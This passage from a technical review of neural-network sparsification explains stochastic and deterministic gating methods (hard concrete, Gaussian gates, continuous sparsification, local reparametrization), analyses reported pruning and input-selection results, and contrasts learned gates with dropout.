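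At any temperature β, the probability that g exceeds 0.5 equals the binary gate's probability of being open. As β approaches 0, the samples approach 0 or 1, but the gradient becomes erratic because a few samples contribute most of it and the rest contribute almost nothing. For example, with a = 0 and u = 0.2, the gate is 0.11 at β = 2/3 and its derivative with respect to a is 0.15. At β = 0.1, the derivative falls to about 0.00001, while a draw of u = 0.5 gives 2.5.

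A high temperature gives smoother gradients but a worse approximation to a binary gate. The gradient estimates are unbiased for the relaxed network but biased for the binary one. In the example, relaxed gates near 0.4 achieve a low loss that no binary gate can match. Maddison and colleagues recommend starting with a temperature β near 2/3, the best single setting in their tests on variables with two, four and eight states. For a two-state variable, any temperature up to 1 keeps the distribution from peaking between 0 and 1.

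If the likelihood uses relaxed gates, the divergence term in the ELBO must use the densities of the relaxed gates and a relaxed prior to guarantee a lower bound on the log evidence. Maddison and colleagues caution that keeping the exact divergence between binary gates does not necessarily give such a bound.

Some methods combine a binary sample in the forward pass with the relaxed derivative in the backward pass. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) does this for simulations of random reactions. The simulation stays exact, but the gradients are still biased. They nevertheless worked well in the applications tested.

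### The hard concrete gate

A binary concrete gate never reaches exactly 0, so it removes nothing during training. Louizos and colleagues fix this by stretching its range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and clipping the result. With stretch limits of −0.1 and 1.1, the hard concrete gate is

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where s is a binary concrete sample. At location 0 and temperature 2/3, three draws of u give:

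| u | Binary concrete sample | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The chance that the gate is open, meaning above 0, has a simple formula:

P(open) = sigmoid(a − β log(0.1/1.1)) = sigmoid(a + 1.60)

When a gate's location parameter is 0, its chance of being nonzero is 0.83. The gate is exactly 0 in 17% of samples, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%. The L0 penalty becomes λ times the sum of the gates' chances of being nonzero, and its gradient can be computed without sampling.

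A clipped sample passes no gradient from the loss to the location. Clipping affects a third of samples at location 0 and about 71% at location −2.40. Louizos and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because ReLU units also block many gradients and networks train well with them. The noise also helps, since a gate that is usually closed still opens in some samples and then receives a gradient.

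### The mismatch between training and use

After training, a user wants one fixed network. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and set each gate to

min(1, max(0, 1.2 × sigmoid(a) − 0.1))

This value often differs from what the rest of the network experienced during training:

| Location | Chance of being open in training | Average gate in training | Gate at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
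| −2.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −1.60 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.40 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1 |

The test-time gate closes at location −2.40, where gates sampled during training are still open 31% of the time and pass on about a tenth of the weight on average. The other weights have adapted to that contribution. Losing it for one connection hardly matters, but losing it for a thousand removes about as much as closing a hundred fully open connections.

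The cut-off is at −2.40 because the test-time formula drops the temperature as well as the noise. If the formula dropped only the noise, by fixing u at 0.5, the gate would close at −1.60, where samples are open exactly half the time. The formula also leaves many gates at fractional values. These do not make the network larger, since multiplying them into the weights gives ordinary weights.

*Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2019) found that the test-time rule could reduce accuracy to random guessing above 90% sparsity. Sampling several masks instead and keeping the best one drastically improved results at high sparsity. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss came from converting to a fixed network, not from the learned probabilities.

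Batch normalization can make the mismatch worse because it rescales each unit using running averages collected during training, under the sampled masks rather than the final one. Jia and Rinard saw a large drop in accuracy in ProbMask, a method that samples masks while moving towards a preset sparsity. Recomputing the averages on each batch raised its accuracy by 12.9% to 17.8%, and fine-tuning the weights under a fixed mask also helped. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) searched for subnetworks of trained image models and avoided the problem by replacing batch normalization with a layer that normalizes each image separately.

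### The clipped Gaussian gate

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* uses a simpler gate:

g = min(1, max(0, m + ε)), with ε ~ N(0, 0.5²)

Here m is a learned mean that starts at 0.5. The gate is open with probability Φ(m/0.5), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so 84% of samples are open at the start. As with the hard concrete gate, gradients pass through unclipped samples and are biased estimates of the gradients for the binary problem.

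The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 so that the penalty takes effect early. At m = 0.5, this standard deviation gives the penalty its largest slope, about 0.48λ. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope would be about 0.000015λ, and the penalty would hardly move the gate.

Normal noise has thinner tails than the logistic noise of the hard concrete gate, which reduces the variance of the gradients. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* compares the two types of gate on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, with each method tuned to keep about six pixels. Over 20 runs, the variance in the number of pixels kept was 1 with Gaussian gates and 3.8 with hard concrete gates, and the pixels kept were much more consistent between runs with Gaussian gates. Accuracy was similar, at 92.4% with Gaussian gates and 91.7% with hard concrete gates. As with the two identical inputs, this instability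 matters little for compression but more for identifying the inputs a task needs.

Methods differ in how they turn these gates into a fixed mask. The original method uses min(1, max(0, m)), which closes a gate when m is 0 or less, even though a gate with m = 0 is open half the time during training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) sets every gate with a positive m to 1. A gate with m = 0.1 averages about 0.25 in training, but the first rule sets it to 0.1 and the second sets it to 1. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, uses the gate's expected value, which better matches the average in training.

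### Deterministic continuous sparsification

Savarese and colleagues remove the randomness altogether. Each connection has a score s, and its gate is

g = sigmoid(ks)

The sharpness k rises exponentially during training, typically from 1 to 200, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the gates. The final mask keeps every connection with a positive score. The masked network therefore behaves much like the network at the end of training, provided that the gates are nearly binary by then.

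This method does no sampling, so its gradients have no sampling variance and are exact for the smooth objective at the current sharpness k. That objective only approaches the binary one as k grows, and gradient descent can still settle on a poor mask. The gradient also vanishes when k is large. For a score of 0.1, the gate moves from 0.52 at the start of training to 0.80 halfway through and almost exactly 1 at the end. Its derivative rises from 0.25 to 2.2, then falls to 0.0000004, which is too small to change the gate.

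Sparsity depends mostly on the initial score, so reaching a particular sparsity can take several runs. Savarese and colleagues varied the initial score between −0.3 and 0.3 and found that λ needed little tuning. The scores made training about 10% slower. Lepori and colleagues chose this method over random gates because it had better pruning results.

Removing the noise is much riskier with a clipped gate than with a sigmoid gate, which explains much of why the cases for and against noise seem to conflict. A clipped gate without noise has a gradient of exactly zero once it closes, while a sigmoid gate still has a small gradient until k becomes large. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* also tested a gate without noise in linear regression, and an input that closed early never returned. With noise, a useful input in one example closed and then reopened after 4,000 passes through the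 data.

### Local reparametrization

Skaaret-Lund and colleagues avoid sampling the gates at all. A unit needs only the sum of its gated inputs, so they sample that sum directly. With inputs xᵢ, inclusion probabilities ρᵢ, weight means μᵢ, weight standard deviations τᵢ and a fixed bias b, the sum has

mean = b + Σ xᵢρᵢμᵢ

variance = Σ xᵢ²ρᵢ(τᵢ² + (1 − ρᵢ)μᵢ²)

The first part of the variance comes from uncertainty about the weight and the second from uncertainty about the gate. If the bias is uncertain too, the method adds its variance. It then draws one standard normal number for each unit, multiplies it by the standard deviation and adds the mean. Both formulas are smooth in ρ, so the gradient reaches the inclusion probabilities without any relaxation.

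This also reduces the variance of the gradients and saves time. On a fully connected network, one pass through the data took about 4 seconds, against 13 for the earlier method that sampled every gate and weight. Accuracy was comparable on handwritten digits and Japanese characters, and slightly lower on images of clothing (87.8% against 88.8% for the pruned networks).

The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no small group of terms dominates. For example, with 100 inputs of 1, weights drawn from N(1, 0.1²) and each connection included with probability 0.5, the sum has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 5, and the normal approximation is good.

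With only one such connection, the true distribution has half its probability at 0 and half in a narrow peak around 1. The normal approximation has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 31% of its samples fall between 0.3 and 0.7, where the true distribution has less than 0.1% of its probability. Training on those samples optimises the network for sums that almost never occur.

Having few connections is a problem for the normal approximation only while their gates are undecided. If every remaining gate is certain to be on, the sum of normally distributed weights is exactly normal, however few there are. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues sampled the sums directly and confirmed that their distribution was approximately right. Their pruned network for digits kept about 10% of its connections, an average of 57 per unit, so the sums generally had many terms. A unit that depends on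 two or three undecided connections would be a harder test of the approximation.

### One complete training loop

The following loop trains hard concrete gates, with some steps borrowed from other methods:

1. Initialize the weights as usual and leave most gates open. Louizos and colleagues draw the locations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, centred to match the network's usual dropout rate. A rate of 0.5 gives a centre of 0, so gates start with an 83% chance of being open.
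2. Train only the weights at first. Jia and Rinard freeze the masks for the first 10% of training, because weights change erratically early on.
3. For each small batch of examples, draw one u per gate, compute the gates and multiply the weights by them. Sharing a mask across the batch increases the variance of the gradients, but it lets the computer skip closed groups of weights.
4. Compute the average loss per example and add λ/N times the expected number of open gates, where N is the number of training examples. For a λ of 0.1 nats and 60,000 images, the coefficient is about 0.0000017.
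5. Calculate the gradients, and update the weights and locations together.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a schedule. The simplest one keeps λ at zero during the warm-up and constant afterwards. ProbMask tightens the sparsity gradually instead, and BinMask lowers the learning rate of its scores from 0.001 to 0.00001 so that the mask settles.
7. Compute the test-time gates, delete the connections whose gates are 0, and multiply the other gates into their weights. Then fix the mask and fine-tune the weights. In their pruning experiments, Savarese and colleagues fixed the mask after 160 passes through the data and fine-tuned for 40 more.

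The last step differs from the median probability model, which keeps only connections with an inclusion probability above 0.5. For example, a hard concrete gate at location −2 is open in only 40% of training samples, but its test-time value is 0.04, so the loop keeps the connection at 4% of its weight. A user who wants a Bayesian reading of the mask should apply the 0.5 rule to probabilities trained with the full ELBO.

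### Common failures and remedies

Sometimes nearly all the gates close because the penalty acts from the first step, while a useful connection may take much longer to start reducing the loss, since the weights around it are still random. Forgetting to divide λ by N has the same effect, since it makes the penalty 60,000 times too strong in the example above. If a whole layer closes, no information from the input gets through, and the earlier layers get no gradient from the loss. Starting with open gates, training the weights first and lowering λ all help. Louizos and colleagues also suggest a separate λ for each layer, which can protect small layers.

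The opposite failure is that gates never settle at 0 or 1. The signal may be weak, or a fractional gate may fit the data better, as in the example with a target of 0.4. Lowering the temperature or raising the sharpness pushes gates towards 0 or 1. For weak signals, *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* recommends stopping training early and thresholding the gates at a value such as 0.5, because waiting for them to converge can overfit the weights. BinMask's gates are always binary but can keep flipping, so Jia and Rinard average the mask over recent steps when selecting inputs. With the full ELBO, an intermediate probability may be the correct answer.

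A gate that closes early stays closed if it then receives no gradient. This problem is harder to notice, because the final network can look tidy. Noise reopens some gates by chance, and the straight-through estimator keeps sending gradients to closed ones. BinMask also limits its scores to between −1 and 1, so at a learning rate of 0.001, a gate at the lower limit can reopen after about 1,000 consistent updates. Without the limit, its score could fall much lower. Continuous sparsification offers less protection. When Savarese and colleagues train in several rounds, they reset the sharpness and the scores of the surviving connections, but not the scores of the suppressed ones.

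### Comparisons between estimators

Jia and Rinard tested BinMask on selecting inputs and on pruning image classifiers. In selecting inputs, it had higher average accuracy on five of six benchmarks than Gaussian gates, a neural version of the lasso (a penalty on the absolute size of weights) and a classical statistical score. In pruning, it beat ProbMask at every high sparsity they tried and lost in a few other settings. It reached up to 97% sparsity with no statistically significant loss of accuracy, with λ at or near zero. Training with BinMask took 3% to 11% longer than training the full network, and ProbMask took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as BinMask.

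They also report that 75% of BinMask's masks converged, compared with 8.86% for Gaussian gates. A mask counted as converged if at most a fifth of its values lay between 0.15 and 0.85. This comparison favours BinMask because its values were running averages of gates that were already binary. Such an average approaches 0 or 1 as soon as the gate stops flipping, while training has to move a Gaussian gate's probability there.

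The accuracy results are better evidence that a plain straight-through mask can compete with more elaborate estimators. They do not show the effect of the estimator alone, because BinMask also differs in its warm-up, optimiser and lack of sampling. Jia and Rinard attribute the results to separating weights from masks. They did not include hard concrete gates in these tests.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum have the opposite preference in a narrower setting, where only the gates train and the weights keep their random initial values. They compare Gaussian gates with edge-popup, which ranks connections by learned scores and uses a straight-through gradient. On a large image classifier, both methods reached 88% accuracy, but the Gaussian gates removed 90.5% of the connections and edge-popup removed 50%. The paper gives no result for edge-popup at 90% sparsity on that network, so part of the gap may come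 from the sparsity chosen for edge-popup. On handwritten digits, the two methods used different networks.

Neither comparison changes the estimator while keeping the network, schedule and sparsity the same, so it is easier to choose an estimator by what the user needs. BinMask and continuous sparsification suit a user who wants one fixed mask, because the network trains with nearly the same gates it will use afterward. Local reparametrization suits a user who wants inclusion probabilities, as long as units do not depend on a few undecided connections.

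## Selecting which inputs reach which units

Training with the full ELBO gives every connection an inclusion probability. To turn these probabilities into a readable network, a user applies a threshold to the gates and then deletes the connections that are no longer on a path from an input to an output.

### The 0.5 threshold

The median probability model, which uses a cut-off of 0.5, makes the fewest expected mistakes if wrongly keeping a connection is as bad as wrongly dropping one, as *SelectPFN* (2026) notes for variables in regression. If a connection has a 0.8 probability of being needed, keeping it is a mistake with probability 0.2, and dropping it is a mistake with probability 0.8. If wrongly dropping a connection were four times as bad as wrongly keeping one, the best cut-off would be 0.2.

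Errors in the probabilities matter only when they move a probability across the threshold. If the exact probability is 0.45 and the approximation is 0.55, the user keeps a connection that should be removed, but this adds only 0.1 expected mistakes. If the exact probability is 0.05, the same approximation adds 0.9 expected mistakes.

The rule counts mistakes one gate at a time, so it does not guarantee that the remaining connections work together. With three identical copies of a needed input and the prior from the earlier two-copy example, each copy has an exact inclusion probability of about 0.37, so the rule would drop all three. A mean-field approximation usually avoids this because it settles on one copy.

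The meaning of 0.5 also depends on how a method uses its gates. Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a narrow normal distribution as the spike, and their gates do not multiply the weights. The gate probabilities affect only the penalty. With a spike of standard deviation σ₀ and the earlier notation for the rest, the best probability for a given weight distribution satisfies

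log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = log(π/(1 − π)) − log(σ/σ₀) + (μ² + τ²)/2 × (1/σ₀² − 1/σ²)

The method therefore ranks connections by μ² + τ², the weight's average square, which makes it close to magnitude pruning with a Bayesian threshold. For π = 0.5, σ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.1, a weight is kept if its root mean square is above 0.22. A weight with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an inclusion probability of about 0.90, although the data leave its sign uncertain. Saha and colleagues nevertheless report that their pruned networks generalised better in all experiments.

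Thresholding replaces an average over many masks with a single mask, which can reduce accuracy. Høyheim and colleagues found that it lowered median accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in their fully connected input-skip networks. They also attached a gated network to a pretrained image model and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Thresholding raised the mean-field version's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%, but cut the normalizing-flow version's accuracy from 95.1% to 75.4%.

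### Open gates on dead connections

A connection can pass the threshold and still have no effect on how the output responds to the inputs. Imagine two inputs, A and B, on the left, three hidden units in the middle and one output on the right. There are nine possible connections, and four have open gates:

- A to unit 1
- unit 2 to the output
- B to unit 3
- unit 3 to the output

The connection from A to unit 1 is dead because unit 1 has no open connection to the output. The connection from unit 2 to the output is dead because no input reaches unit 2. If unit 2 has a bias of 0 and a sigmoid activation, it always outputs 0.5. With an outgoing weight of 2, it adds a constant 1 to the output's sum, so a user can delete the connection and add 1 to the output's bias instead.

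Only the connections from B to unit 3 and from unit 3 to the output remain. Høyheim and colleagues call such a chain from an input to an output an active path. A computer can find every connection on an active path in two sweeps. The first sweep marks every unit that an input can reach, and the second marks every unit that can reach an output. The computer then keeps each open connection that starts at an input or a unit marked in the first sweep and ends at an output or a unit marked in the second.

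The R package *LBBNN* for gated Bayesian networks, available on CRAN, includes an example that sorts raisins into two classes using seven measurements. Of the network's 107 connections, 14 had inclusion probabilities above 0.5, but only 11 of these lay on active paths, which used four of the seven measurements. On 180 raisins held out from training, the thresholded network classified 88.9% correctly, four more raisins than the full model (86.7%).

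The prior affects how many dead connections stay open. Opening a dead connection doesn't improve the fit, so maximizing the ELBO moves its inclusion probability towards the prior. A prior of 0.1 puts that probability well below the threshold of 0.5. The raisin example uses a prior of 0.5, which is exactly at the threshold.

### Letting inputs skip layers

In an ordinary layered network, every input must pass through every hidden layer, even if the output is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. Closing all the units in one layer would therefore block every input. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026), which gates whole units, prevents this by requiring at least one open unit per layer. A layer of K units then has 2ᴷ − 1 possible patterns of open and closed units.

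Høyheim and colleagues instead connect each input directly to every hidden layer and to the output. Units in later layers receive both the previous layer's outputs and all the inputs, with a separate gate on each connection. The gates can then remove an entire hidden layer without cutting off the inputs. If only direct connections from the inputs to the output survive, the network is a linear model, or a logistic regression for classification.

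This flexibility requires more connections at the start. In a network for handwritten digits with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 600 units and 10 outputs, the skip connections raise the number of weights from 836,400 to 1,314,640, an increase of 57%.

An input's depth is the number of layers it passes through from where it enters the network, including the output layer. An input connected directly to the output has a depth of 1, and one that enters at the first of four hidden layers has a depth of 5. An average depth of 1 therefore means that the pruned network is linear, however many hidden layers it had at the start.

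### Connections kept and accuracy

Høyheim and colleagues trained each method ten times per task. They compared the gated networks with an input-skip network trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights, and deleted that network's weights below 0.005. The table gives the median number of weights on active paths and the median accuracy after pruning. For abalone, it gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) instead of accuracy.

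| Task | Weights at start | Gates, mean-field | Gates, normalizing flow | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 1,544 | 2 (99.9%) | 2 (99.9%) | 8 (99.9%) |
| Simulated, non-linear | 1,544 | 45 (99.8%) | 70.5 (99.8%) | 31.5 (99.3%) |
| Breast cancer | 5,580 | 4 (96.5%) | 4.5 (96.5%) | 9.5 (98.2%) |
| Abalone | 43,809 | 24.5 (2.08 rings) | 11 (2.12 rings) | 95 (2.08 rings) |
| Mouse proteins | 62,216 | 140 (99.1%) | 98.5 (97.2%) | 214.5 (99.1%) |
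| Facial expressions | 969,112 | 24 (59.5%) | 24 (58.3%) | 746.5 (63.9%) |
| Handwritten digits | 1,314,640 | 1,157.5 (96.5%) | 886.5 (96.7%) | 12,276 (98.4%) |

The simulated tasks have four inputs, of which only x₁ and x₂ matter. In the linear task, the network must predict whether x₁ + x₂, plus a little noise, is above or below its median. Two direct connections are enough, and the gated networks kept only these two in all ten runs. The L1 networks reached the same accuracy but also sent some of the signal through a hidden layer.

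The non-linear task adds x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² to the sum. A gated linear model reached only about 55% accuracy on it, so the task needs hidden units. The gated networks kept more weights than the L1 network, so gates do not always produce the smallest network. However, the gated networks were slightly more accurate and much better calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.004, compared with 0.032 for the L1 network.

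The breast cancer task is to classify tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. The test set has only 57 tumours, so the gap between 96.5% and 98.2% accuracy is a single tumour. All the gated networks ended up linear, with three to six connections.

In the abalone task, the network predicts the number of rings in a shellfish's shell, which indicates its age. The gated linear models had errors of 2.19 to 2.24 rings, so the hidden units helped a little. The flow version achieved most of this improvement with only 11 weights.

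The mouse data contain 77 protein measurements, and the task is to sort mice into eight groups by genetic type, learning conditions and drug treatment. Because the gated networks again ended up linear, a user can list the proteins that count for or against each group, which could help in choosing proteins for further study.

Pruning removed too many connections when the task was to classify faces as happy, surprised or neutral. Each image had 2,304 pixels, and the gated networks kept only 24 connections. For happy faces, these included connections from pixels around the mouth, which seems sensible. But a network with a horseshoe prior, which shrinks most weights strongly and leaves a few large, reached 68.4% accuracy with about 3,400 weights. A gated network with convolutional layers reached 75.1% after pruning.

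The settings for this task strongly favoured sparsity. All the gates started with probabilities below 0.003, and the slab had a standard deviation of 30. The wide slab adds 3.4 nats to the penalty for every connection, compared with a slab whose standard deviation is 1.

### The result on handwritten digits

Høyheim and colleagues summarise their result on handwritten digits as 97% accuracy with 935 weights, the highest accuracy and the largest network among the ten flow runs. The medians are 96.7% and 886.5 weights, less than 0.1% of the original connections. The gated linear models kept about 600 weights and reached 91.9%, so a few hundred more weights raised accuracy by almost five percentage points.

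The comparison with the L1 penalty does not show how many weights that method would need for about 97% accuracy. The weakest penalty gave 98.4% accuracy with 12,276 weights, and the next one tested gave 92.4% with 2,196. The comparison is also uneven because the gated networks trained for 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, and the L1 networks for 250.

Earlier gated networks kept about 10% of their connections on this task, compared with 0.09% for the mean-field version here. Part of this drop occurs because the earlier figure includes open gates on dead connections. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the lower density may not reflect a noteworthy difference between the methods. They also attribute it partly to the skip connections, which let inputs enter close to the output and leave earlier layers unused.

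### Starting values and depth

The starting values favoured shallow networks on several tasks, so the claim that training finds the right depth needs some qualification. In the linear and breast cancer tasks, connections from inputs started with an inclusion probability of at least 0.993 and connections from hidden units started below 0.007, so these networks were already close to linear when training began.

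Other tasks give better evidence that training can move the depth in both directions. In the mouse task, every gate started above 0.9999, and the pruned networks still ended up linear. In the non-linear task, the gates on hidden connections in the mean-field version started below 0.02, and enough of them opened for the network to reach 99.8% accuracy.

Høyheim and colleagues compare starting with the gates open to backward selection, which removes variables from a full model, and starting with them nearly closed to forward selection, which adds variables to an empty model. They varied the gates' starting probabilities on the abalone data. Higher starting probabilities gave larger and more accurate networks in the mean-field version, but the flow version showed no clear pattern. They trained only one network per setting, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

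### Calibration

Calibration varied greatly between tasks. This table gives the median expected calibration error before pruning, where lower is better. "Learned dropout" is concrete dropout, a method that trains its dropout rates.

| Task | Gates, mean-field | L1 penalty | Learned dropout | Horseshoe prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.142 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| Mouse proteins | 0.072 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
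| Facial expressions | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.210 | 0.028 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

On the breast cancer data, the gated networks were more accurate than those with learned dropout (96.5% against 93.0%) but much worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.142. Most of that error must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence can contribute no more than the share of wrong predictions, which was at most 0.035. At least 0.107 therefore comes from predictions that were correct more often than their stated probabilities implied.

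The prior is a likely cause. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a confident prediction from four connections needs large weights, which a slab with a standard deviation of 1 penalises. The network ranked a malignant tumour above a benign one about 99.8% of the time, so a simple rescaling of the outputs after training, known as temperature scaling, could correct much of the error. Høyheim and colleagues list not needing this step as an advantage of their method, but the step would probably help on this task.

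### When an irrelevant input resembles a relevant one

The method's main failure appears when an irrelevant input is strongly correlated with a relevant one. Høyheim and colleagues tested this by replacing x₃, which has no effect on the output, with a mixture of x₁ and the original x₃. With a share of 0.9 for x₁, the correlation between x₁ and the new x₃ is 0.99. The table shows how many of the ten runs kept x₃:

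| Task | Share of x₁ in x₃ | Correlation | Gates, mean-field | Gates, flow | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-linear | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-linear | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Non-linear | 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At the highest correlation, a share of 0.9, all the methods failed equally, and every gated network kept the irrelevant input on both tasks. Høyheim and colleagues write that the L1 network, unlike their own method, struggles to identify the true inputs at higher correlations. This is true of the non-linear task at a share of 0.5, but on the linear task at the same share, the flow version failed in every run while the L1 network never did.

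Accuracy does not reveal the error, because it stayed at 99.7% or higher for the gated networks. Repeating the training does not reveal it either, since all ten runs gave the same wrong answer. In the earlier example of two identical inputs, different runs could keep different copies, which would show that the choice was arbitrary. The mean-field linear model's choice also varied between runs on the non-linear task, where it kept x₁ in five runs and x₃ in the other five.

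The deeper networks probably kept both inputs because gates and weights adapt to each other. Early in training both inputs are available, so the network learns to use both. The weight of x₁ adjusts to the contribution of x₃, so closing only x₃'s gate makes the predictions worse. Retraining the weight of x₁ would correct this, but the gradient for a single gate measures its effect with the other weights held fixed. To test for this, a user can remove one of two correlated inputs, retrain, and check whether accuracy falls.

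### Explaining a single prediction

The list of active paths shows which inputs a network can use. Høyheim and colleagues also explain individual predictions by calculating how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. This calculation is particularly simple in a ReLU network because the network is a linear function as long as no unit switches on or off.

Consider a network that computes

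output = 0.5 + 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 0.3x₂

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the ReLU unit is on, and the network equals −1.5 + 2x₁ + 0.3x₂ for all nearby inputs. At x₁ = 0, the unit is off and the network equals 0.5 + 0.3x₂, so a small change in x₁ has no effect. The explanation of the network's output therefore differs between inputs.

In general, the slopes are the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which standard software can calculate. For a classifier, the output used is the value before it is converted into a probability, such as the log-odds. To show uncertainty, the method samples the weights many times, calculates the slopes for each sample, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the slopes, called a credible interval.

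In the raisin example from CRAN, one measurement had an average slope of −1.37, with an interval from −2.73 to −0.45, so increasing it clearly lowered the output. Another had an average slope of −0.04, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.85. The network uses this measurement, but the direction of its effect is unclear.

The three excluded measurements had slopes of exactly 0 and intervals from 0 to 0. The method samples weights only after fixing the mask, so these intervals do not reflect uncertainty about which connections the mask should keep. They therefore do not show that the measurements are certainly irrelevant.

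### What the proof covers

Høyheim and colleagues prove that the linear formula is exact in some region around an input if the network's activation functions are continuous and piecewise linear and no unit's sum is exactly at a switching point. The proof doesn't give the size of the region, which may be very small. A slope may therefore poorly predict what happens when an input changes a lot or disappears.

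The result holds for any ReLU network, with or without gates. Gates only shorten the explanation by removing inputs and paths. "Exact" also refers to the network's own calculation, so if the network keeps an irrelevant correlated input, the slopes will accurately reflect its use of that input.

Two established explanation methods can give the same slopes. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near an input, and its coefficients approach the slopes as the number of samples grows, provided all the samples come from the input's linear region. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a reference input to the actual input. It gives each slope multiplied by the input's distance from the reference only if the whole line lies in one linear region, which is a demanding condition.

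The main experiments used sigmoid units, which are not piecewise linear. The proof therefore does not cover the pruned networks that kept hidden units, such as those for the non-linear task, abalone and digits. Many of the other pruned networks had no hidden units left on their active paths, so their slopes are the weights of a linear model and hold for all inputs.

Høyheim and colleagues trained separate ReLU networks to demonstrate the explanations:

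- On the linear task, the slopes were the same for all three cases shown, as they should be.
- On abalone, the slope for shucked weight (the weight of the meat) differed between three animals.
- On digits, the network had 1,115 weights and 95.47% accuracy. For an image of a 7, the pixels in the top bar counted against the answer 4 and in favour of the answer 7.

The explanations in the last two examples are plausible but cannot be checked against the correct slopes, which are known only for the linear task. Active paths are defined only for fully connected layers, so this kind of explanation does not extend to networks with convolutional or transformer layers.

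### Necessary, dispensable and variable connections

A threshold at 0.5 treats a connection that is almost certainly needed the same as one that is only slightly more likely to be on than off. In *Learning credit assignment*, Li and Huang (2020) sort connections into three groups. Very important connections are always present and have a fixed weight, unimportant ones are always absent, and the rest vary in presence, weight or both.

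Their main network for handwritten digits has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs. Each connection has a probability of being absent, a mean weight and a variance. As in local reparametrization, training samples each unit's summed input from a normal distribution. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty that limits the means and variances. It doesn't include a divergence from a spike-and-slab prior, so the resulting probabilities are not posterior inclusion probabilities in the sense of the ELBO.

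The connection probabilities are also partly ambiguous, because the prediction error depends only on the mean and variance of each connection's contribution. A weight of exactly 1 that is present half the time has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Training cannot distinguish it from a weight that is always present and has the same mean and variance. This makes the probabilities of the variable connections hard to interpret, but it does not affect the other two groups, whose contributions have no variance. The divergence term in the ELBO would distinguish the two kinds of weight.

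After training on 10,000 images, most connections were either always present or always absent. Networks sampled from the learned distribution still classified digits accurately, so many different subnetworks could do the same task. In networks with a third hidden layer, the share of absent connections was highest in the middle layers. Li and Huang interpret this pattern as a sequence of encoding, recoding and decoding, but they did not test that interpretation directly.

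They tested whether the groups differ in importance by changing connections in the first layer of the trained network. Switching off very important connections reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number chosen at random. Switching on unimportant connections with random weights did not reduce accuracy. The effect was weaker in deeper layers, which had fewer very important connections.

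This is better evidence than the learned probabilities alone, but both comparisons were somewhat easy to pass. A random selection of connections includes many that were already absent, and switching those off changes nothing. A stricter test would use a random selection from only the connections that are usually present. Also, pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always blank, so connections from them do little whatever their weights are.

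In *Ensemble perspective for understanding temporal credit assignment*, Zou, Li and Huang (2021) extended the model to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They trained these networks to classify digits from pixels read in order and to combine information from several senses, and again found that a set of important connections determined the network's overall performance.

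## How learned gates differ from dropout

Dropout and learned gates both sample random masks during training. Dropout uses a fixed probability that a unit is off, so training prepares the weights for a huge number of subnetworks, and the finished network combines them all. With learned gates, training moves each gate's probability of being off towards 0 or 1, so the sampled masks become more alike until they describe roughly one subnetwork.

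### Why a learned rate needs an extra term

Training error alone cannot set a useful dropout rate. Suppose a connection adds m on average to a unit's sum, and the sum should be y. If the connection is off with probability d, and its weight is scaled up to keep the average at m, the expected squared error is

(y − m)² + m² × d/(1 − d)

The second part is the variance that dropout adds. When m = 1, this variance is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5, 0.25 at 0.2, and 0 at 0. Gradient descent on this error would therefore lower the rate to 0. For a useless connection, m is 0 and every rate gives the same error.

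The outcome depends on what a method adds to the training error. A term that favours randomness holds the rates at intermediate values. A cost for each open gate pushes the rates of useless gates towards 1, so that the user can prune them. The methods in this table, most of them explained below, make different choices:

| Method | Random in training | Learned | Left at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
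| Dropout | Binary mask over units | Weights | All units |
| Concrete dropout | Nearly binary mask over units | Weights, one rate per layer | All units |
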